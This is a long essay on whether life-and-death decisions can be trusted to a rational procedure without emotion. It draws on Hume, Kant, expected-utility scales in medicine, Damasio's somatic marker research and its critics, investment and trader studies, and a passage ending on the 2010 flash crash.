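# Can critical decisions be trusted to a rational procedure without emotion? Feeling, moral sense and the limits of optimising an objective function

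## What would it mean to decide by reason alone?

Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece over whether reason or feeling should govern a decision when the two disagree. The view that reason should prevail goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, and its most prominent advocates were the Stoics, a later school, according to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*. The modern argument is about procedures as well as people. A decision procedure is a fixed method that takes in facts about a situation and returns a choice, such as a formula for granting bail or a computer program that trades shares. Such a procedure never gets tired or frightened. People disagree about whether that makes it fit for life-and-death decisions, partly because they use the word "rational" loosely.

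An emotion is a response to something as good, bad, threatening or unjust. It usually combines an appraisal (that dog is dangerous), a bodily change (a faster pulse), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (to run). Detachment means keeping one's emotions from influencing a decision. A detached person may still have emotions; a surgeon, for example, may be fond of a patient and still operate as she would on a stranger. Moral sense is the capacity to recognise that something is right or wrong without first deriving it from a rule. An objective function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the decision procedure tries to make that number as large as possible.

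### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls a decider "purely rational" may mean that it feels nothing, that it has no moral sense, or that it maximises one number. These traits need not go together, though it is easy to assume they do because robots in popular films usually have all three.

Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to the sufferings of others, but who helps them anyway because he sees that he ought to. His moral sense is intact, and he acts on it without adding up benefits and harms. He lacks only sympathy, but in theory we can imagine him without his other feelings too. Whether a real person could lose that much feeling and still choose well has to be judged from the evidence on brain-injured patients.

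A dog is close to the reverse case. It has plenty of fear and affection but, as far as anyone can tell, no concept of moral wrong. It can also run from a fire without using a numerical scale. Someone can maximise a single number while having strong feelings and a conscience. For example, a donor might weep at reports of a famine, think it plainly wrong to let people starve, and for that reason send money to whichever charity saves the most lives per pound.

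Keeping the claims apart matters because evidence against one may not count against another. If people who lose their emotional responses choose badly, that counts against deciding without feeling, but not against maximising a number, which the donor does with her feelings intact. Coolness doesn't guarantee decency either. Kant, who admired self-control, thought that "the coolness of a villain" makes him both more dangerous and more abominable.

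### Where the ends come from

David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that a decider that reasoned perfectly but cared about nothing would never do anything. On Hume's account, reasoning works out relations among ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects, but neither is enough to make anyone act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and if he had no interest in the debt, the total would not lead him to do anything. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another doesn't matter to a person who is indifferent to both.

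Hume then argued that reason cannot oppose a passion either, because only an impulse can hold back another impulse and reason produces none. He saw the supposed conflict between reason and passion as a conflict between two passions, and concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also held that a passion cannot be true or false, because it does not represent anything. It can be called unreasonable only loosely, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Outside those two cases, he thought, no preference is contrary to reason, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Hume did not recommend that preference, but he argued that whatever is wrong with it is not a mistake in reasoning.

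Hume's "passion" is broader than "emotion" as defined above. It includes what he called calm passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. So a person who seems to be deciding coolly may be acting on a calm passion. Because "passion" is this broad, Hume's argument also proves less than admirers of emotion sometimes want. It shows that a decider needs an end, not that it needs emotion. A chess program has no emotion, but its programmers gave it the end of winning.

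Kant denied that reason only finds means. He distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given some end that they will, from a categorical imperative, which binds them whatever their ends. His example is a man in difficulties who considers making a promise that he does not intend to keep. Kant first asks whether the lie would be prudent, and grants that it might be. Whether it would be right is a different question, and Kant offers a test for it that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* sets out in four steps:

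1. State the plan as a personal policy: "I will make a false promise when that gets me money."
2. Imagine the policy as a law of nature, so that everyone in such a position acts on it.
3. Ask whether one can even conceive of carrying out the plan in that world.
4. If so, ask whether one could rationally will to do so.

The false promise fails at step 3. If everyone made false promises to get money, nobody would accept a promise, so there would be no practice of promising for the liar to exploit. This reasoning relies on neither sympathy nor a forecast of good and bad results.

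Even so, on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Kant's moral agent feels something akin to awe and fear when acting from respect for the moral law. Kant differs from Hume in putting recognition of the law first, with the feeling accompanying it. Kant also doubted that happiness could be reduced to a single number, because he thought nobody can form a definite idea of the sum of satisfactions that makes it up. He found it unsurprising that a man with gout should eat what he likes today rather than give it up for an uncertain total.

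A follower of Hume will say that the cold man's sense of duty is one more calm passion. Kant could not refute this by pointing to anyone's conduct, because he conceded that experience can never show with certainty that someone acted from duty alone. The disagreement is therefore about whether there is anything a reasoner must will regardless of what it happens to care about, and philosophers are still divided. On either view, a decision procedure needs more than skill at finding means. Hume thought that ends come from passion, and Kant that they can come from a power of reason that does more than calculate. A procedure that only calculates has neither source, so somebody has to give it its ends.

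### One choice, several scales

The standard theory of how to choose under uncertainty is built around this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as "a minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which values are appropriate. Its usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good or how preferred an outcome is, and expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If an act can lead to outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

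EU = p₁ × U(o₁) + p₂ × U(o₂) + …

The formula does not require selfish preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that a person can prefer to die rather than let his child die, and the utilities will reflect that. The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to be pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists now take it to measure preference.

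Suppose a patient has a choice of two treatments. Treatment A gives 5 years of life for certain. Treatment B gives 12 years or immediate death, at even odds. If utility is the number of years, A scores 5 and B scores ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6, so B is better. But many people feel that the first few years matter more than the later ones. One way to express this is to let utility be the square root of the years. Then A scores √5, or 2.24, and B scores ½ × √12, or 1.73, so A is better. On this scale the gamble is worth the same as 3 years for certain.

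Both calculations are correct, and both scales rank the outcomes the same way, with 12 years above 5 and 5 above death. But they differ in how much better they make 12 years than 5, compared with how much better they make 5 than death, and the advice depends on that comparison. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the choice, so it makes no difference whether we count in months or years. Taking square roots does alter that comparison, which is why the two calculations give different advice.

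The choice of scale has practical consequences in medicine. Health economists commonly measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life adjusted downward for poor health. Zaim, Redekop and Uyl-de Groot (2023), in *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, note that this measure assumes a straight-line scale, on which a gamble is worth its average. They review a 2017 survey by Shafrin and colleagues, who asked 84 lung cancer patients and 96 physicians to choose between a therapy with a fixed survival time and one with a variable survival time that averaged 30 months. The patients were willing to gamble, and on average the fixed therapy had to offer 41.6 months before they regarded the two as equal. For the physicians the figure was 29 months. Shafrin and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's answers, valuing survival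 as years to the power 1.39 for patients and 0.97 for physicians. The physicians' curve is almost a straight line.

Applied to treatments A and B, the four scales give these results (scores are comparable only within a row):

| Utility scale | Score of A | Score of B | Certain years worth as much as B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of years | 2.24 | 1.73 | 3.0 | A |
| Years to the power 0.97 (physicians) | 4.76 | 5.57 | 5.9 | B |
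| Years | 5 | 6 | 6.0 | B |
| Years to the power 1.39 (patients) | 9.37 | 15.81 | 7.3 | B |

The square root describes these patients poorly, although it looks like ordinary caution. If treatment A gave 6½ years instead of 5, A would score higher on the physicians' scale, but B would still score higher on the patients' scale. A doctor who calculated without error on her own scale would then steer the typical patient to the treatment that patient wants less.

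Asking the patient settles the matter only up to a point. If a patient's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, their choices among gambles determine a utility scale for them. But the scale records what the patient prefers, and those preferences may come from hope, dread or a wish to see a grandchild grow up. Neither the scale nor any further calculation can show whether those preferences are wise.

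A second gap is that years of life are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people really want, which is presumably a life worth living. Economists often use money as a proxy for happiness in the same way. A proxy works well enough as long as it rises and falls with the thing it stands for.

### Mr Spock and rational feelings

If calculation needs ends from somewhere else, the popular picture of the rational person as someone without feelings seems odd. The best-known example is Mr Spock of *Star Trek*. O'Leary's *Reason and Emotion in the Moral Life* cites him and the android Data as characters who supposedly judge more clearly because emotion does not interfere. Critics call such a character a "Straw Vulcan", after Spock's species and the straw man argument. Julia Galef developed the criticism in a 2011 talk, transcribed as *Communicating rationality to the public*.

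Someone who decides without emotion still has to predict how emotional people will act, and Spock fails to do this in Galef's first example. His shuttle has crashed on a hostile planet, and he decides to display superior weapons, expecting the inhabitants to see that they are outmatched and flee. Instead, they get angry and attack. Spock complains that he is not responsible for their unpredictability, but he has long experience of creatures who act from anger, and he reasoned badly by ignoring that experience.

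Vulcans have emotions but suppress them, so Spock is an example of detachment. Galef accepts that he is partly right, because emotion does distort judgement. Anxious people, for example, overestimate risks. But Spock's model doesn't explain where goals come from. In Galef's view, people have goals only because they care about some outcomes more than others, and caring is emotional. This restates Hume's argument, which Kant would reject.

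Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, reached a similar conclusion by another route in the essay *Feeling Rational* (2007). He argues that an emotion is irrational when it rests on mistaken beliefs or on careless ways of forming them. If a hot iron approaches someone's face and he believes that it is cool, his calm is irrational. Yudkowsky treats calm as "an emotional state, rather than a privileged default", so it has to fit the facts just as fear does. Better reasoning may therefore make a feeling stronger, for instance in someone who had been avoiding grief by denying a death. O'Leary recounts a similar view from Aristotle, who held that the courageous person feels fear in the right amount and at the right things.

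The test is a good one, but it covers only the effect of beliefs on feelings. The economist Robin Hanson objected in reply to Yudkowsky that strong emotions also bias beliefs. An angry man finds evidence of insult everywhere, and his anger then fits his beliefs. A feeling based on true beliefs can also do harm. Galef's examples include jealousy and spite that make a person worse off and prompt no useful change.

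Another weakness of the defence is that it defines rationality so that it can never fail. Galef ends by telling the audience that anyone who keeps getting wrong answers by acting "rationally" is doing it wrong. That is little help to a hospital deciding whether to adopt a formula, because the hospital needs to know whether it can trust this particular procedure, with its scale and blind spots.

### What trust in a procedure could mean

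Deciding by reason alone could, in one sense, mean predicting outcomes accurately. If a program estimates a 50% chance of surviving treatment B, about half of the patients who take B should survive. Anyone with enough records can check this by counting survivors, and the result doesn't depend on whether the program feels anything.

It could also mean behaving soundly in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a patient has a heart condition that will kill her within six years whatever she takes. Treatment B then gives her an even chance of six years at most, and A is better on every scale in the table. A program with no field for heart disease will still recommend B, and its good record on other patients won't reveal the mistake. A doctor might notice the problem, and a well-designed program might at least detect that the case is unusual and pass it to someone.

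Finally, trust could mean that someone will answer for the result by explaining why the patient got B, correcting what can be corrected and accepting any blame that is due. On the Kantian view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant, only competent moral agents can bear responsibility. An AI system is no more a moral agent than a calculator is, and the danger is that its designers and users come to believe they have handed their duties over to it. This argument would apply even to a program that never made an error. A formula may predict survival better than any doctor at the hospital even though nobody there can say who chose its utility scale.

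## What happens to people who lose their emotional responses?

Neurologists have met real people who, like Kant's imaginary man of cold temperament, know what they ought to do but feel very little. The best known is a patient the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had been a good husband and father with a successful business career until a brain tumour the size of a small orange pressed on both his frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed the tumour and the tissue it had damaged. The damage was worst in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. It went deeper on the right side, where much of the frontal lobe stopped working.

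### Knowing without feeling

After the operation, Elliot still scored in the superior range on intelligence tests. His memory, attention, language and arithmetic were sound, and he even did well on a card-sorting test that most people with frontal damage fail. Damasio's colleagues checked whether he had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. They asked him what might happen if a bank teller handed someone too much money, and whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Elliot considered consequences at least as much as healthy people do, and he justified his moral answers at an advanced level. Later studies, however, found that patients like him judge some other dilemmas unusually.

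Yet he needed prompting to get ready for work, and once there might spend a whole afternoon deliberating over whether to sort a client's papers by date, size or relevance. He lost that job and then others. Against his friends' warnings, he went into business with a disreputable partner and lost all his savings. He divorced, married again and divorced again. By the time Damasio met him, he was living in the care of a sibling, and the authorities had refused him disability payments because several professionals had found his mind intact. In one test session he produced a long list of sensible ways to handle a social problem, then added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

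Damasio paid little attention to Elliot's emotions at first, because plenty of successful people are reserved. But over many hours of conversation Elliot never showed sadness, impatience or frustration, and Damasio felt he was suffering more from Elliot's story than Elliot was. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that used to move him no longer did. This differs from detachment, because Elliot had no turmoil to keep out of his decisions.

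By 1994 Damasio's group had studied twelve people with similar frontal damage, and all of them combined poor decisions with flat emotion. The group measured this flatness through skin conductance. Emotion makes the sweat glands release slightly more fluid, too little to notice, and the skin then conducts electricity better. Healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain showed this response when they saw disturbing pictures among bland ones, but the patients with frontal damage did not. Their sweat glands worked normally when something startled them, and they could explain afterwards that a picture was horrifying or sad. One volunteered that he knew the pictures ought to disturb him but that they didn't.

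### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio begins his explanation with a business owner who can win a valuable client, but the client is the archenemy of the owner's best friend. To decide by calculation alone, the owner would have to estimate the income over several years, the damage to the friendship and how that damage would fade, then convert it all to a common scale. Damasio thinks that anyone who decided this way would take far too long or lose track, because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A procedure with a large memory would not have that limit, but it would still need the common scale.

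He proposed that people avoid most of this work by using what he called somatic markers, from the Greek word for body. A somatic marker is a bodily response, learned from experience, that steers later choices. It would work like this:

1. Someone chooses an option, it turns out badly, and the body reacts unpleasantly.
2. The brain, relying especially on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
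3. When the person later considers a similar option, the brain sets off the bodily state again. Sometimes it skips the body and only imitates the signals that the body would have sent, which Damasio calls the "as if" loop.
4. The signal draws attention to the bad outcome, either as a gut feeling or without the person noticing. A good outcome can produce an encouraging signal in the same way.
5. The person drops some options at once and reasons about the few that remain.

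On this account, emotion narrows the options, and reasoning often makes the final choice. Someone without the markers could still reason, but would have to work through every option.

Damasio illustrates both sides of this with another patient, who had ventromedial damage and drove to the laboratory one winter day on icy roads. The patient saw the driver ahead of him skid, brake in panic and slide into a ditch. He then drove calmly over the same patch of ice, following the correct procedure. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, and he spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When the researchers finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine. (The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has drawn on a similar case in discussing what AI systems may lack.)

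On the ice, the patient faced a known hazard with a known remedy, and fear could only have got in the way. The two dates he was choosing between were about equally good, so further analysis was worth almost nothing, but he had no sense that he should stop. Damasio's description of this as a missing feeling of boredom or embarrassment is plausible, but the anecdote would look the same if the injury had damaged some other way of judging when to stop thinking.

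### Four decks of cards

Elliot's troubles didn't show up in ordinary tests, so Antoine Bechara, a researcher in Damasio's laboratory, devised one that was more like real life. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the payoffs or that the game will stop after 100 cards, and may not take notes.

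Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, set out the payoffs card by card. For the first ten cards of each deck they come to this:

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total after eight cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | +$800 | −$250 |
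| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$400 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as decks C and D, but in the long run they lose an average of $25 a card, while C and D gain $25. To do well, a player has to give up the larger immediate payments.

Bechara's group reported three main studies, which *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) summarises. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) compared six patients with 44 healthy people. The healthy players sampled all the decks and gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. Elliot, one of the patients, did no better when he played again months later, although at the end of the game he could tell which decks were bad.

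In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), Bechara, Tranel and colleagues added skin conductance measurements for seven patients and 12 healthy players. Both groups responded after winning or losing. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to respond before choosing a card, and more strongly before choosing from A or B. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses. Bechara and colleagues took this as a sign that the patients lacked the signals that mark an option as bad.

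The group's best-known claim, made in 1997, was that an unconscious emotional signal had guided healthy players before they knew why they were choosing well. The researchers had stopped ten healthy players and six patients after every ten cards to ask what they thought was going on. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around the 50th card and a clear idea by around the 80th, but their skin responses and their preference for the good decks had begun to appear before the hunch. About three of the ten healthy players played well without ever working the game out, and half the patients still played badly after working it out.

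It was less clear what the patients were getting wrong. To test whether they were ignoring losses, the group built a reversed game in which every card carried a penalty and only some brought a reward. The good decks had larger penalties per card. Damasio reports that Elliot and other patients played this version about as well as healthy people, which suggested that losses still mattered to them. However, Dunn and colleagues describe a later study from the same laboratory in which such patients did badly on the reversed game too. The later result better fits the laboratory's own diagnosis, "myopia for the future", because someone who considers only the next card should avoid decks with large penalties, even if they pay more later.

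### How much did the players know?

Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the 1997 questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew. In 2004 they had 40 healthy people play, half answering the original open-ended questions and half answering detailed ones. The detailed questions asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating and estimate the deck's average result. Players in this group who were choosing well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices, and some understood a good deal within the first 20 cards. They named the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. The two groups took similar numbers of cards from the good decks, on average 64 out of 100 with the detailed questions and 59 with the original ones, which suggests that the detailed questions hadn't taught players much.

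If players know which decks are good by the time they start choosing well, that knowledge can explain their choices without an unconscious signal. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the central claim of the hypothesis had always been that emotional signals help people reason, whether or not they are conscious of the signals or of the facts. They also asked why, if conscious knowledge causes the skin responses, the patients who understood the game had none. Those patients knew which decks were good but still chose badly, and Bechara and colleagues thought that emotion normally leads people to act on what they know.

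Dunn and colleagues see this reply as a retreat, because the laboratory had earlier emphasised unconscious guidance. I think their criticism is fair when applied to the 1997 claim, which has lost most of its support.

The question about the patients is harder to answer, but it rests on only three of the six patients. Healthy players also sometimes depart from a strategy they know is best, and Maia and McClelland offered a more ordinary explanation for this. The players may try a bad deck again to learn more about it.

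Healthy players are an unreliable standard in any case. When Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data, they found that players had avoided deck A but mostly not deck B. With the original questions, players took an average of 27 cards from B and 28 from D, although B loses money overall and D makes it. In both decks, nine cards in ten carry no penalty. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players were following the frequency of gains and losses, with little foresight of any kind, emotional or deliberate. Dunn and colleagues add that about a fifth of healthy adults choose mostly from the bad decks, and presumably these people have not ruined their lives as Elliot did.

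### Does the signal come from the body?

Even if something warns players off the bad decks, it may not be the skin response. In the original game the bad decks also have the largest wins and losses, so players might sweat because the stakes are high. Dunn and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the larger wins and losses. People still learned to choose the good decks, but they now had stronger skin responses before choosing from them. Damasio's group answered that a marker can signal a good outcome as well as a bad one. That is consistent with the hypothesis as Damasio first stated it, but it means that a large response before either kind of deck can count as support for the hypothesis.

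A more direct test uses people whose brains receive less feedback from their bodies. Patients with spinal cord injuries at the neck, who have lost much of this feedback, played the card game as well as healthy people. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nerves from producing responses such as sweating and a racing heart, played better than healthy people. If good play depended on those responses, they should have played worse.

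Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the face and the hormones still send signals, or that the brain was using the "as if" loop, which imitates signals from the body. Either may be true, but Dunn and colleagues point out that no experiment could block both every bodily signal and the brain's imitation of them, so these replies make the hypothesis very difficult to disprove. They did find reasonable evidence that the brain regions Damasio named are involved in such decisions.

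Part of the trouble is that the hypothesis contains more than one claim. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, separates a general version from a specific one. In the general version, bodily states embody our preferences, and we can't decide at all without those states. In the specific version, they help us decide by anticipating the long-term results of our options. The patient with the appointment book seems to illustrate the general version, because he couldn't settle on either date. The card game is supposed to test the specific version, since the patients who play it have no trouble choosing cards but choose the wrong ones. Colombetti finds neither version well supported, arguing that the game is a poor test of the specific claim and that it isn't clear what result could count against the general one.

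Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow tried a different game, in which players earn points by pumping up an on-screen balloon and lose any points they haven't banked if it bursts. Jarrett (2017) reports in *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* that players sweated more after a burst, which looks like the first step in Damasio's account. But how much they were sweating at a given moment was unrelated to whether they then pumped or banked.

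Later work on the card game is slightly more favourable. In 2019 Simonovic and colleagues combined the skin conductance studies in two meta-analyses. They found that people with larger anticipatory responses tended to play better, with a small to moderate effect, yet people also responded more strongly before choosing a risky deck. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, explain how both can be true. The first result compares different people, and someone absorbed in the game may sweat more throughout and pay closer attention. Damasio's hypothesis is about what happens within one person from one choice to the next, and averaging a player's 100 responses into one number hides this.

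They therefore separated the two effects in existing data from 49 healthy players, who made 4,900 choices in total. Early in the game, when a player's response was one standard deviation above that player's own average, the odds of choosing a risky deck were 14% higher, which for a typical player at the start means a probability of about 58% instead of 55%. The effect was detectable only over roughly the first 30 cards, and the evidence that it changed during the game fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Players who responded more on average did not choose significantly better.

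Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that the response starts as an early sign of risk and may later push players towards the safe decks. Their results show only the early stage, when larger responses came before riskier choices, whereas an effective warning should lead to safer ones. The way the responses are measured may partly explain this, because researchers assign each response to the deck the player picks. If a player thinks about deck B, feels uneasy and picks C, the unease is recorded under C. So the data can't rule out a useful warning, but after three decades the direct evidence for one is weak.

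### What a brain injury can show

The tissue an injury removes may do several jobs. Maia and McClelland suggested that the patients' real problem was difficulty changing what they had learned when the rules seemed to change. Deck B pays $800 over its first eight cards, and then a single penalty exceeds the whole gain. Anyone who has come to like the deck must unlearn that preference. Some patients with ventromedial damage fail at much simpler tasks that require this kind of unlearning. If patients haven't learned that the deck is dangerous, they will choose it and have no reason to sweat beforehand. The missing skin response would then be another result of the learning problem, not the cause of the bad choice.

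Bechara and colleagues also answered this objection. Many such patients pass the card-sorting test, which also requires them to abandon a rule that has been working. In the gambling game they do leave a bad deck after a loss, but they return to it sooner and more often than healthy players. Bechara and colleagues also argued that the signal to stop is itself emotional. This last argument nearly settles the question by definition, because it counts any signal that makes someone change course as an emotion. The patients who could name the bad decks are still hard to explain with a simple learning account, though they might have learned the facts in words without changing the habit.

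Patients in whom only feeling or only choice is impaired would help to decide between these explanations. Dunn and colleagues describe a patient, RMB, with damage to the left frontal lobe that included part of this region. RMB's verbal and bodily responses to emotional pictures were normal, but RMB still did badly at the card game. The patients with autonomic failure are close to the reverse case, since their bodily responses were blunted but they chose well. RMB is only one person, and the patients with autonomic failure had not lost their emotions completely, but both cases suggest that the bodily response and the ability to choose well are more separable than Damasio thought.

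Elliot's case shows that a person can have a superior intellect, know the social rules and reason well about morality, and still be unable to run his own life. His loss of feeling may be the reason, or he may have lost something else he needed at the same time. Even a firm link between feeling and choice in people would not prove that every decision-maker needs emotion, because one that works differently might manage without it.

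His case also has little bearing on people who put their feelings aside for a particular task. Bechara and colleagues accept that patients like him do better than healthy people at some tasks, such as one investment game. Damasio thought that a pilot landing in bad weather must not let feelings disturb the details of the landing, but needs a sense of responsibility for the passengers to keep the larger goal in place. Elliot could attend to details for a whole afternoon but lost sight of the larger goal.

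## Does detachment make better traders?

The best-known evidence that feeling less emotion can be profitable comes from an investment game. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave each player $20 and 20 chances to bet. In each round, the player either kept a dollar or handed it to the experimenter, who tossed a coin. The player lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. Players received their final balance as a gift certificate.

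Fifteen of the players had damage in brain circuits that process emotion. Eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps the region Elliot lost), four to areas on the right side that register the state of the body, and three to the amygdala. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. Shiv and colleagues compared them with 19 healthy people and with seven control patients who had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and had done well on the same task.

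### A coin that favours the bettor

A dollar staked on the coin returns $1.25 on average (½ × $2.50), so anyone who wants to make money should bet every time. A player who does so finishes with $25 on average and has only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than the original $20, which happens if seven or fewer of the 20 tosses land tails.

| | Patients with damage to emotion circuits | Healthy people | Control patients |
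|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Rounds invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Rounds invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Expected earnings at that rate | $24.19 | $22.88 | $23.04 |
| Actual earnings | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

Each bet adds 25 cents on average, so a player can expect $20 plus 25 cents for each of the 20 rounds in which they invest. The patients should therefore have earned about $1.30 more than the healthy people. They earned $2.90 more, and the other $1.60 was luck. The control patients had bad luck, since they invested slightly more often than the healthy people but earned $2.73 less. The investment rates are therefore better evidence than the earnings.

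That is even truer of a companion study, *The dark side of emotion in decision-making* (Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara, 2005), which added 32 people near the end of residential treatment for drug or alcohol dependence. They invested in 80.9% of rounds, which would be expected to leave them with an average of about $24, but they averaged $27.20. To earn that much, they needed tails on about 58% of more than 500 tosses, which would happen with a fair coin less than once in a thousand such series. The figures for healthy people are the same in both papers, so the people in treatment are the only clearly new evidence.

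Something that happened during the game must have put the healthy players off investing, because the typical healthy player invested in 80% of the first five rounds and only 40% of the last five. An arithmetic mistake would not explain this decline. Someone who subtracts the stake first gets ½ × ($2.50 − $1), or 75 cents, and wrongly concludes that a dollar kept is worth more, but a player who made this mistake would have avoided investing from the start.

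Shiv and colleagues blame myopic loss aversion, the tendency to judge each bet on its own and give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose a player counts every lost dollar double. A single bet scores ½ × $1.50 − ½ × $2, or minus 25 cents, so the player refuses. If the same player judges the total over all 20 tosses instead, doubling it only if it is a loss, the series scores about plus $4.46. The player can therefore choose well here by considering the whole series, without having to feel less.

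### Why the same patients did well this time

Indifference to losses can be a handicap in the card game and an advantage in the coin-toss game. A loss in the card game is evidence about the deck it came from, and a player who ignores it will go back to a bad deck. Coin tosses are independent of each other, so losing one gave the healthy players no reason to become cautious about the next.

The games also differ in that players know the odds of the coin toss (risk) but start the card game without knowing the odds (ambiguity). Shiv and colleagues raised this difference and said they did not know whether it explained the results.

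Another problem is that betting was the better choice in every round of the coin game, so someone who bet without thinking would have looked like a perfect investor. If tails had paid $1.50 instead of $2.50, betting every time would have lost an average of 25 cents a round, or $5 over 20 rounds. The study didn't include such a version, so it can't show whether the patients judged the bet better or were simply readier to take any bet.

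The result probably applies best to people saving for the long term. Shares have historically returned much more than bonds, and economists have used myopic loss aversion to explain why so many people prefer bonds anyway. A saver who reacts less to each bad month would probably do better. But a professional trader seldom knows the odds, and a loss may mean the odds have changed.

### Traders who can feel their hearts

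Traders often credit their successes to gut feeling. *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor* (Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2016) tested whether traders who sense their bodies more accurately make more money. Its participants were 18 men at one hedge fund who bought and sold futures, usually holding them for seconds or minutes and at most a few hours. They earned only a share of their own profits, and the study took place during the volatile end of the European debt crisis.

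Each trader sat at rest and silently counted his heartbeats over six short intervals, without feeling for a pulse, while a sensor recorded the true number. The score is 100% minus the error as a percentage of the average of the two counts. For example, a trader who counted 50 beats when there were 60 would be off by 10, which is about 18% of the average of 55, so he would score 82%.

The traders averaged 78.2, against 66.9 for a comparison group of 48 men of similar age, mostly students. Traders with higher scores tended to have higher profits and longer careers. Differences in score accounted for about a quarter of the differences in profit. The five traders with up to four years' experience averaged 68.7, about the same as the comparison group, while the eight with more than eight years averaged 85.3 and their scores varied less. Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that traders who sense their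 bodies poorly are less likely to survive in the market.

Eighteen people is a small sample for that conclusion. The researchers did not follow the traders over time, so they never observed anyone being weeded out. The main profit analysis used only 16 men, because one was a manager with no profits of his own and another's earnings were so high that they distorted the figures. Kandasamy and colleagues say they could not establish causation. One alternative they find credible is that successful traders have more time for exercise, which slows the heart and makes its beats easier to detect. They argue against it by noting that the score still predicted profit after they allowed for heart rate and body mass.

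A more basic objection to the counting test is that a person can score well by knowing roughly how fast hearts beat and estimating how much time has passed. If a man's heart beats 75 times a minute and he counts seconds instead, he scores 78%, almost exactly the traders' average, without feeling his heartbeat. People who trade within seconds may be unusually good at judging short intervals. Ring and colleagues had already studied in 2015 how beliefs about heart rate relate to heartbeat counting, and called their paper "a cautionary tale about interoceptive awareness" (interoception is the sensing of signals from inside the body).

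A second test in the London study should have been harder to pass by guessing. Each trader heard a series of tones and judged whether they were in time with his heart or slightly late. His score was unrelated to his counting score, his profits or his years in the job. Kandasamy and colleagues think the task is also difficult because people must match a sound to a sensation. Even so, if sensing the heart helps traders, both tests should have shown some sign of it.

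Even a firmer result would not be evidence against detachment, because a trader can treat his racing heart as a clue about the market without acting out of fear.

### The program that ignored the price

Computer programs have no bodily signals to read, and by 2010 they were trading heavily in American markets. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an event now known as the flash crash. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates their joint findings to 30 September, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length.

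A mutual fund company wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall in price. It decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a program set to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

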